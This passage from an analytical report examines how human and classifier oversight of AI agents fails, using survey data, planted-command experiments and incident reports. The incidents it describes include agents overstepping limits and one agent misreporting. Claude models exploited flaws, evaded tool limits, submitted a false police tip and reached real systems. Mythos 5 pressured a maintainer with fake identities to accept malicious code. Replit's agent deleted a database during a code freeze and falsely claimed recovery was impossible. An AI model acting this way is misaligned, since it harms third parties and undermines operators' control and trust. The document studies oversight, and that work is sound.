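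The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they appear. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that. If the mix of reasons was the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

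Anthropic also treats a rise in interruptions by customers and a fall in interventions by its own staff as encouraging. Each interpretation is reasonable, but if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether oversight is getting better or worse.

Comparing new and experienced users is also difficult because they may be different kinds of people. The figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, in which case the curve would rise even if nobody's habits changed. The published averages also don't show how often users interrupt in auto-approved sessions, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who auto-approve.

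Anthropic offers two more explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and beginners may approve each action because that is the default setting. It cautions that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking is harder than in programming, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it. Refunds are one such case, since no automatic test can confirm that a customer's lamp arrived broken. Anthropic sells the product it studied and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, so outside researchers should repeat the analysis.

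### Telling justified trust from slipping standards

The two readings make different predictions about data that nobody has yet published:

| What researchers could measure | If trust is justified | If standards are slipping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted harmful actions that users stop | Holds steady or rises with experience | Falls with experience |
| Where users switch on auto-approval | Mostly where mistakes are easy to undo | Also where mistakes are costly |
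| What users do after a serious error | They approve actions by hand until someone fixes the cause | They soon return to auto-approval |
| Errors that an independent recheck finds | Stay level or fall as users approve less | Rise as users approve less |

The planted actions would be the most informative because they measure d directly. Researchers would follow the same users from their first session and occasionally have the agent attempt something harmless but forbidden. Other experimenters have similarly put dangerous requests among ordinary approval prompts. The results might support both readings. A programmer with 750 sessions could notice a bug faster than a beginner would, but take longer to notice an agent reading a password file, because they have seen hundreds of bugs and no stolen passwords.

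Researchers could make some of the other measurements using only existing logs. In spring 2026, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. A similar arrangement could let researchers compare interruptions in auto-approved and manually approved sessions, or track individual users before and after an error.

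An organization would also need to know how many harmful actions the manual approvals caught. If beginners catch 60% by reviewing each action, and experienced users catch 20% by watching the agent work, the switch from reviewing to watching has greatly reduced control. If beginners click "allow" on nearly everything and catch 5%, turning the prompts off loses very little, and the experienced users' 20% is an improvement.

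## Why human approval often fails as a check

A reviewer at the retailer needs the time, evidence, knowledge and authority to refuse a wrong refund, and a reason to expect that some refunds are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci add that the reviewer needs the organization's protection, because someone who is allowed to refuse may still suffer for slowing things down.

Reviewers need time, evidence, knowledge, authority and a reason to expect errors, and an approval prompt supplies none of these. The company can provide the first four by hiring and training people and designing better screens. It's harder to give reviewers a reason to expect errors, because they form their expectations from the prompts they see, and nearly all of those are harmless.

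### How harmless prompts teach people to click

Suppose again that 2% of refunds above $500 are wrong, and that a careful check takes two minutes. A reviewer who checks every refund will come across a wrong one about every 100 minutes. A colleague who approves forty in a morning without reading them finishes more than an hour earlier and has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of approving no wrong ones. Unless somebody else notices a mistake, the colleague gets no sign that reading the refunds would have made a difference.

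In psychology, habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated signal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs without evaluating them because the dialogs looked familiar.

Programmers report similar habits with agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the actual share of careful readers may be lower.

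About three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on these requests is sensible, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, an ordinary command that executes whatever code is in the script. In that study of 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

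### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic described an experiment that measured how often people refuse a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

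Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model), rather than the user, judges whether the agent's actions are safe. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, these figures determine the rest of the table:

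| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less effective where a second check was most needed. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

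In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless or the agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the contrast doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands.

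Many users have also turned off some or all approval prompts, consistent with the finding that people auto-approve more as they gain experience. By June 2026, 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to approve shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost any code.

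### How far the result applies

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way at work. The testers risked none of their own files, which probably made them less careful than real users. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them more likely to refuse. The figure could therefore be too low or too high for real users.

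The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have got through more prompts before the planted one appeared, which would put more fast clickers in the group with 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce the same pattern, and the survey answers make it plausible, but an experiment would need to randomize when the planted command appeared to separate the two explanations. Anthropic does not describe how the vendor chose the timing.

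The experiment's results don't include a false-alarm rate either, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and be useless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the system, offers some reassurance with separate data showing that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the agent at Anthropic.

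Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, though this evidence is weaker than the experiment. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the gap could come from how many sessions are flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates will be 6% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and may do so based on the task.

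The company published these results while arguing for a new default, and a week later auto mode became the standard setting for many new sessions. It also designed the comparison and has not listed the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resemble the commands the classifier was built to block. Even so, most of these objections can't explain the whole 75-point gap.

Other experiments found much higher refusal rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information the prompt showed.

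| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log of earlier steps | 20 | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

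People who see a bad request every two or three prompts soon have reason to watch for more. This probably explains part of the difference, though the reviewers and tasks also differed. "Refused" also has a slightly different meaning in Yan's experiment, where 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but some participants may have welcomed it. Real agents seldom go wrong as often as every two or three actions, so the higher rates are probably too optimistic for everyday work.

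### Moving the check to a classifier

For routine programming, Anthropic's results are a good argument for having a classifier instead of a person review an agent's actions. If people miss 86% of dangerous commands and a classifier misses 11%, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got past the classifier than past people. Auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, but Anthropic reports that business customers using it submit only about 25% more code changes.

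A company that makes this switch still has to test how well its new check works. The 89% applies to one set of planted commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

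In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so an approval prompt could still be useful in such cases if they read it.

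Classifiers can also be poorly calibrated. Yan tested one that sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user could forbid a whole category. It failed to stop 14% of the tools a ban should have covered. Referring low-confidence classifications to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier gave most of its mistakes high confidence scores.

Managers can overestimate a classifier just as they overestimate reviewers. A director who reports that "the system catches 89% of dangerous actions" is applying Anthropic's result to a different agent, with different tools and different ways of causing harm. Anthropic's October update announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps on several plans, although the published data cover only Claude Code. A classifier is easier to test than a person, however. The retailer could run thousands of invented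 refunds through one overnight, with no loss of accuracy from fatigue.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though its experiment gives little reason to expect that they would review them well. They might do better if such reviews were rare and they knew the stakes were high, but the experiment did not test that.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

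Problems are hard to notice at an approval prompt, because it interrupts other work and usually shows very little. Someone reviewing finished code has more time and more evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 programmers notice problems in finished code. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

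When the code was correct, there was nothing to detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, and they had to get the checks to pass before submitting their work. They found and fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest of the six tasks to 75% on the easiest, while average confidence in the finished code stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

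Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that organizations tend to treat as one. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. *Behavioral oversight* is what they observably do to evaluate it, such as reading code, running tests or asking the agent questions. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the fault. At the retailer, these correspond roughly to the managers' belief (B), the record of clicks, and the measured catch rate (A).

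Participants did at least some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, or 92%. In 40 tasks, they examined a risk specific to the task. For example, the agent's billing code in one task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Task-specific checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 tasks. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. A company that counted checking activity would have reported 92%, although people fixed only 39% of the defects.

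Participants' judgments of their own work had some value, since they were more likely to have caught the defect when they rated themselves as more thorough than they usually did. The 39% figure depends on which defects the researchers planted, and some participants said they would have checked more if more had been at stake.

### What developers do in practice

In daily work, developers choose how much to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents in July and August 2025. They describe four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Developers rarely watched the agent run. Many instead put effort into planning and broke the work into small pieces so they had less to review at the end.

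Developers found the code difficult to review because they had not written it and there was a lot of it. Asking the agent to fix one problem could change other parts of the code, so they had to review it all again. They coped by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

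Each shortcut is reasonable up to a point, but *Looks Fine to Me* reports silent defects that show how trusting passing tests can fail. One developer who worked on larger systems still read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, so developers elsewhere may work differently, especially on the longer tasks that agents can now complete.

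Researchers found similar habits in people supervising earlier automated systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews this work and applies it to agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Later researchers studied *complacency*, in which people monitor a reliable machine less closely, and *automation bias*, in which they accept its suggestions, even wrong ones. People who only watch a process also lose track of its current state, which makes it harder to step in.

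Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct. Their paper is a position paper, and this feedback loop is a hypothesis. Their evidence that using AI erodes people's skills is also early, and includes self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at finding defects, although the study's 36 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect.

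Another objection is that people will learn to judge agents' requests, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long sequence of steps. This makes adapting harder, but people can still learn from their errors if they find out about them.

### When human review works

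Reviewers do better when the prompt shows what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Sometimes even a detailed description of the next step is not enough. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can tell that the request breaks the user's rule only by looking at the earlier steps.

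Reviewers in that experiment approved 32.5% of unsafe requests when the prompt included the user's original instruction and a log of those steps, compared with 55.0% when it gave a short description. Stating the combined consequence in plain words lowered the rate to 24.2%, but that further drop could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw the plain statement took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% instead of 92%). At the retailer, a comparable screen would show the customer's message, a photo that loads, the order and the relevant line of the returns policy.

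Reviewers can spend twice as long on each decision only if they have fewer decisions to make, which is the purpose of a threshold like the retailer's $500. Asking people to set their own rules about which actions need approval may not help. In Yan's experiment, one group chose in advance whether to allow actions such as spending money or deleting files, forbid them, or have the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw a prompt for every action. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

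Knowledge also appears to matter. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Time and knowledge probably work together, since participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) as on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes).

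Reviewers can start expecting errors again if they learn about the ones they missed. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects before Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had done, and 51% afterward, though practice may explain some of the increase. The effect of a single failure may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a yearly training course would do little. Regular tests with planted errors could remind reviewers more often.

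There is less evidence about authority. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the actions they approve and that companies not reward them for speed. They also suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. None of the experiments with approval prompts varied the consequences of a refusal for the reviewer. At the retailer, a target of forty refunds an hour would make refusing much harder, because it leaves 90 seconds for a check that takes two minutes.

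## Failures of oversight at AI companies and their customers

An experiment with planted commands measures how often a check fails under conditions the experimenter chose. Incidents seldom give a usable failure rate, but they show what organizations were relying on when an agent did something nobody intended. Some of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic and the UK government's testing institute, which know more about AI agents than most organizations that deploy them.

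### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam. It never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the department's complaint that it had heard nothing for months.

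Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company notified the police, reports that Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

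The model's own restraint seems to have been the main safeguard against a false tip. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website, apparently when it was supposed to stop before submitting them, which suggests that no technical block prevented it. The retailer would be in the same position if it asked its agent to leave refunds above $500 to a person but gave it a key that let it issue them.

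Anthropic kept transcripts of its models' actions, and a review of them that began in July uncovered most of the cases. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the review first covered cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system. It later expanded to tests where Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access to grade it on realistic tasks. So for some of the 81 days, the evidence was probably on file but nobody had looked for it.

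Anthropic has since begun modifying its training to make such behavior less likely. It also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. The company reports that the tools blocked every case it described. This is weak evidence that the tools will catch other kinds of misconduct, because Anthropic already knew about these cases when it tested them.

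### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic's review had already uncovered more serious incidents. On July 30, the company disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner was responsible. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed the unauthorized access.

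The people running the tests wrongly believed that the tests were completely cut off from the internet. The instruction alone doesn't prove they believed this, because test designers sometimes give a model false information on purpose. But Anthropic calls the connection a mistake, so the instruction reflected what they thought was true.

Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But it left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in that set. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

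The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The breadth of the search is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a small test of its accuracy. If the search catches a share d of such incidents, and each is equally easy to find, the chance of catching all four is d⁴. That chance is 5% when d is 47%, so a search that misses half of such incidents could plausibly have found these four. The true share may well be much higher, but to find out, Anthropic would need to test the search on incidents its designers did not know about.

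All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so they are better evidence of one faulty arrangement than of four separate failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier would have been useful in January because it does not depend on anyone's belief about whether the test is offline.

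### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. The agents ran inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the institute's other systems. AISI let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools.

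AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to people being vigilant.

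The conduct began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff shut down every run within an hour. They could evidently stop the agents quickly once they knew of a problem, but they had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the agents had up to three days to act.

AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and by its own account "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. As with NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage, an old decision became the default. But NASA kept accepting larger departures from its design, whereas AISI's arrangements could have become less safe without changing. A company that replaces the model behind its refund agent faces the same problem even if nobody changes the $500 threshold.

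Mistakes in the test also contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions also went too far. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. AISI says it had been unclear whether models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

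After the incident, AISI began building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is also checking past tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed, and it plans an outside review by METR. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

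### The deletion of a customer's database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from a customer's descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

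The freeze was only an instruction in a chat. The agent still had the access it needed to delete the database, and no separate system checked whether it followed the instruction. The Australian banks and insurers that relied on policy instructions to control staff use of AI tools had a similar weakness, although Lemkin gave his instruction to the software itself.

Lemkin found the loss while working with the agent, which wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. A customer who accepted the agent's message might have lost the data for good.

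Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said that such a deletion should never be possible. The company said it would automatically separate development databases, where an agent can experiment, from live ones, and add a mode in which customers could plan changes with the agent without letting it edit their code. Separating the databases matters more because it limits the agent's access even if the customer forgets to ask for a freeze. Most of the public detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Masad's response confirms the deletion.

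### Google DeepMind's reliance on ordinary oversight

An organization can also rely on a check without knowing whether it works, which is a problem even if nothing goes wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, the safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind published in 2025. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Scheming is when an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

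DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when used inside the company. It claimed that human employees under default oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. An AI under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that they were too weak to make it dangerous.

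The tests of Gemini matter only if the claim about human employees is true. DeepMind supports that claim by arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The safety case labels the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model, worked example, case study or data. They concluded that the claim was "better understood as an intuitive analogy".

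Two incidents show that a harmful change can get through ordinary controls without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

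The counterexamples refute DeepMind's claim as worded, but they are weaker against the argument behind it. Both were accidents at other companies, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage under its own controls. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. CrowdStrike is the better example, because an AI trying to cause such damage might need to get only one harmful change past an ordinary review.

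The reviewers also object that DeepMind never specifies what its oversight consists of in practice. They doubt the analogy between agents and employees, because agents work faster, can produce more than people can review, and may all make the same mistake at once.

DeepMind had already listed several weaknesses in its argument and called them important, but maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future. One of its researchers clarified the main claim before the review began, and the company was able to comment on a draft. The review's main text includes no reply to the objection about oversight. In DeepMind's defense, the safety case may have been exploratory research. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, but they judged it by the standards for such a decision.

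The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people arguing for their own product. They had no access to DeepMind's actual controls, which may be excellent. They established that the company had claimed a high level of oversight without publishing evidence to support it. The size of the oversight gap is therefore unknown, because actual oversight was not measured.

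### Which abilities were missing

The four incidents can be sorted by the six abilities that make up control:

| Case | What people relied on | Time until someone noticed | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | The model's restraint | At most 81 days | Limiting, reviewing, stopping | Recording |
| Tests thought to be offline | The absence of an internet connection | About seven months for the January incident | Knowing, limiting, stopping | Recording |
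| AISI's cybersecurity test | An earlier judgment about internet access | Up to three days | Limiting, reviewing | Recording, stopping (once noticed) |
| Replit's deleted database | An instruction to change nothing | Noticed while still working with the agent | Limiting, reviewing | Undoing |

In every case, the agent had access that its task did not require, or the access it did require was too broad. People trusted an instruction, an assumption or the model's judgment to keep the agent within bounds. Most later fixes replaced that trust with a technical restriction.

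In the offline tests, Anthropic knew that the agents existed but not which of them could reach the internet, and its first search missed a whole set that could. A register that listed every agent but recorded the wrong access for some of them would have the same fault.

Nobody at the organizations running the agents reviewed the harmful actions in advance, so these incidents add little to the evidence about approval prompts. However, the maintainer's refusal of the malicious code shows that a person who examines a suspicious request can stop it.

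### What incidents cannot show

Recording looks like the most reliable ability in the table, but it would look that way even if most companies kept poor records, because documented failures come disproportionately from organizations that keep good ones. Anthropic and AISI could describe what their agents had done because they had transcripts. An organization without transcripts might never learn of a similar incident, and would have little to publish if it did.

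The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Without METR's involvement, the public count might still be three. Affected organizations can't be relied on to report the rest, since two of them had missed the intrusions and the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip.

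Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose is misleading, because companies find and publish different shares of their incidents. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, finds 16 and publishes them all. Another has 100, finds 10 and publishes five. The second company has five times as many incidents but discloses less than a third as many. DeepMind faced a similar disadvantage, because the reviewers could criticize its reasoning about oversight only after it had published that reasoning. Barrett and colleagues worry that such criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and they stress that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

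Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred, as well as a complete list of incidents. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. AISI does provide these figures. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, included an action outside the test's scope. But the runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The filters were also off and the task was unusually hard, so the 21% figure does not estimate how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

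The small amount of harm in these cases is not good evidence of control either. Harm stayed low largely because of a spam label, a careful maintainer and a rollback function that the agent had wrongly dismissed. The spacecraft experiments showed that people tend to judge a decision by its outcome, but the same weak limits could have led to a much worse result.

Finally, an incident alone doesn't prove that anyone overestimated their control. If the retailer's managers believe that reviewers catch 95% of wrong refunds, they should expect a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one miss in 20 wrong refunds. A company that publicly reports a bad refund may therefore have judged its control accurately. But if managers believe that reviewers catch every wrong refund, a single miss is enough to refute that belief.

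By that standard, the tests that Anthropic thought were offline are the clearest example of overestimation. Someone wrote the belief into the instructions beforehand, without qualification, and it was false. AISI's case is fairly strong because the institute admits that it did not anticipate the agents' conduct, but it wrote this after the event, when people can misremember what they expected. Lemkin ordered a code freeze, but a customer may give an order without being sure that the agent will obey. The police tip is the weakest evidence of the four. It shows that Anthropic's limits failed, but showing that the company had overestimated them would require an estimate from before July 18.

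## How to measure the gap between stated and actual oversight

Incidents rarely reveal both what managers expected of a check and how often it works, but a planned test can measure the difference.

### Testing the refund review

The retailer's managers expect reviewers to catch 95% of wrong refunds above $500. The company could test this in five steps:

1. Write the claim down as a number. "We have a strong review process" can't fail a test, but "reviewers refuse 95% of wrong refunds above $500 before the money leaves" can.
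2. Ask the managers to predict the result, with a range, before the test starts, so that hindsight can't change their answer.
3. Choose the actions the test covers. They have to match the claim, so a wrong refund of $300 doesn't belong in this test.
4. Test a random sample without warning. Someone outside the review team prepares wrong refunds, and software adds them to the ordinary queue at random times.
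5. Publish the difference between the claim and the result, with its uncertainty. The company should commit to this in advance, because it will be tempted to publish only good results.

This is a *seeded test*, in which someone plants harmless errors to see whether a check catches them. The payment system has to cancel any planted refund that a reviewer approves, just as Anthropic made sure its planted commands would not run.

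Many claims need to be split into smaller ones before anyone can test them. For example, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) divides the claim that a developer's monitoring works into several parts, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they are trusted.

Suppose the retailer plants 60 wrong refunds and reviewers refuse 24. Measured detection is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%, and the gap is 95 − 40 = 55 percentage points. Another 60 refunds would probably give a slightly different figure, so the company also needs an interval. A standard one for a share is Wilson's:

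(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

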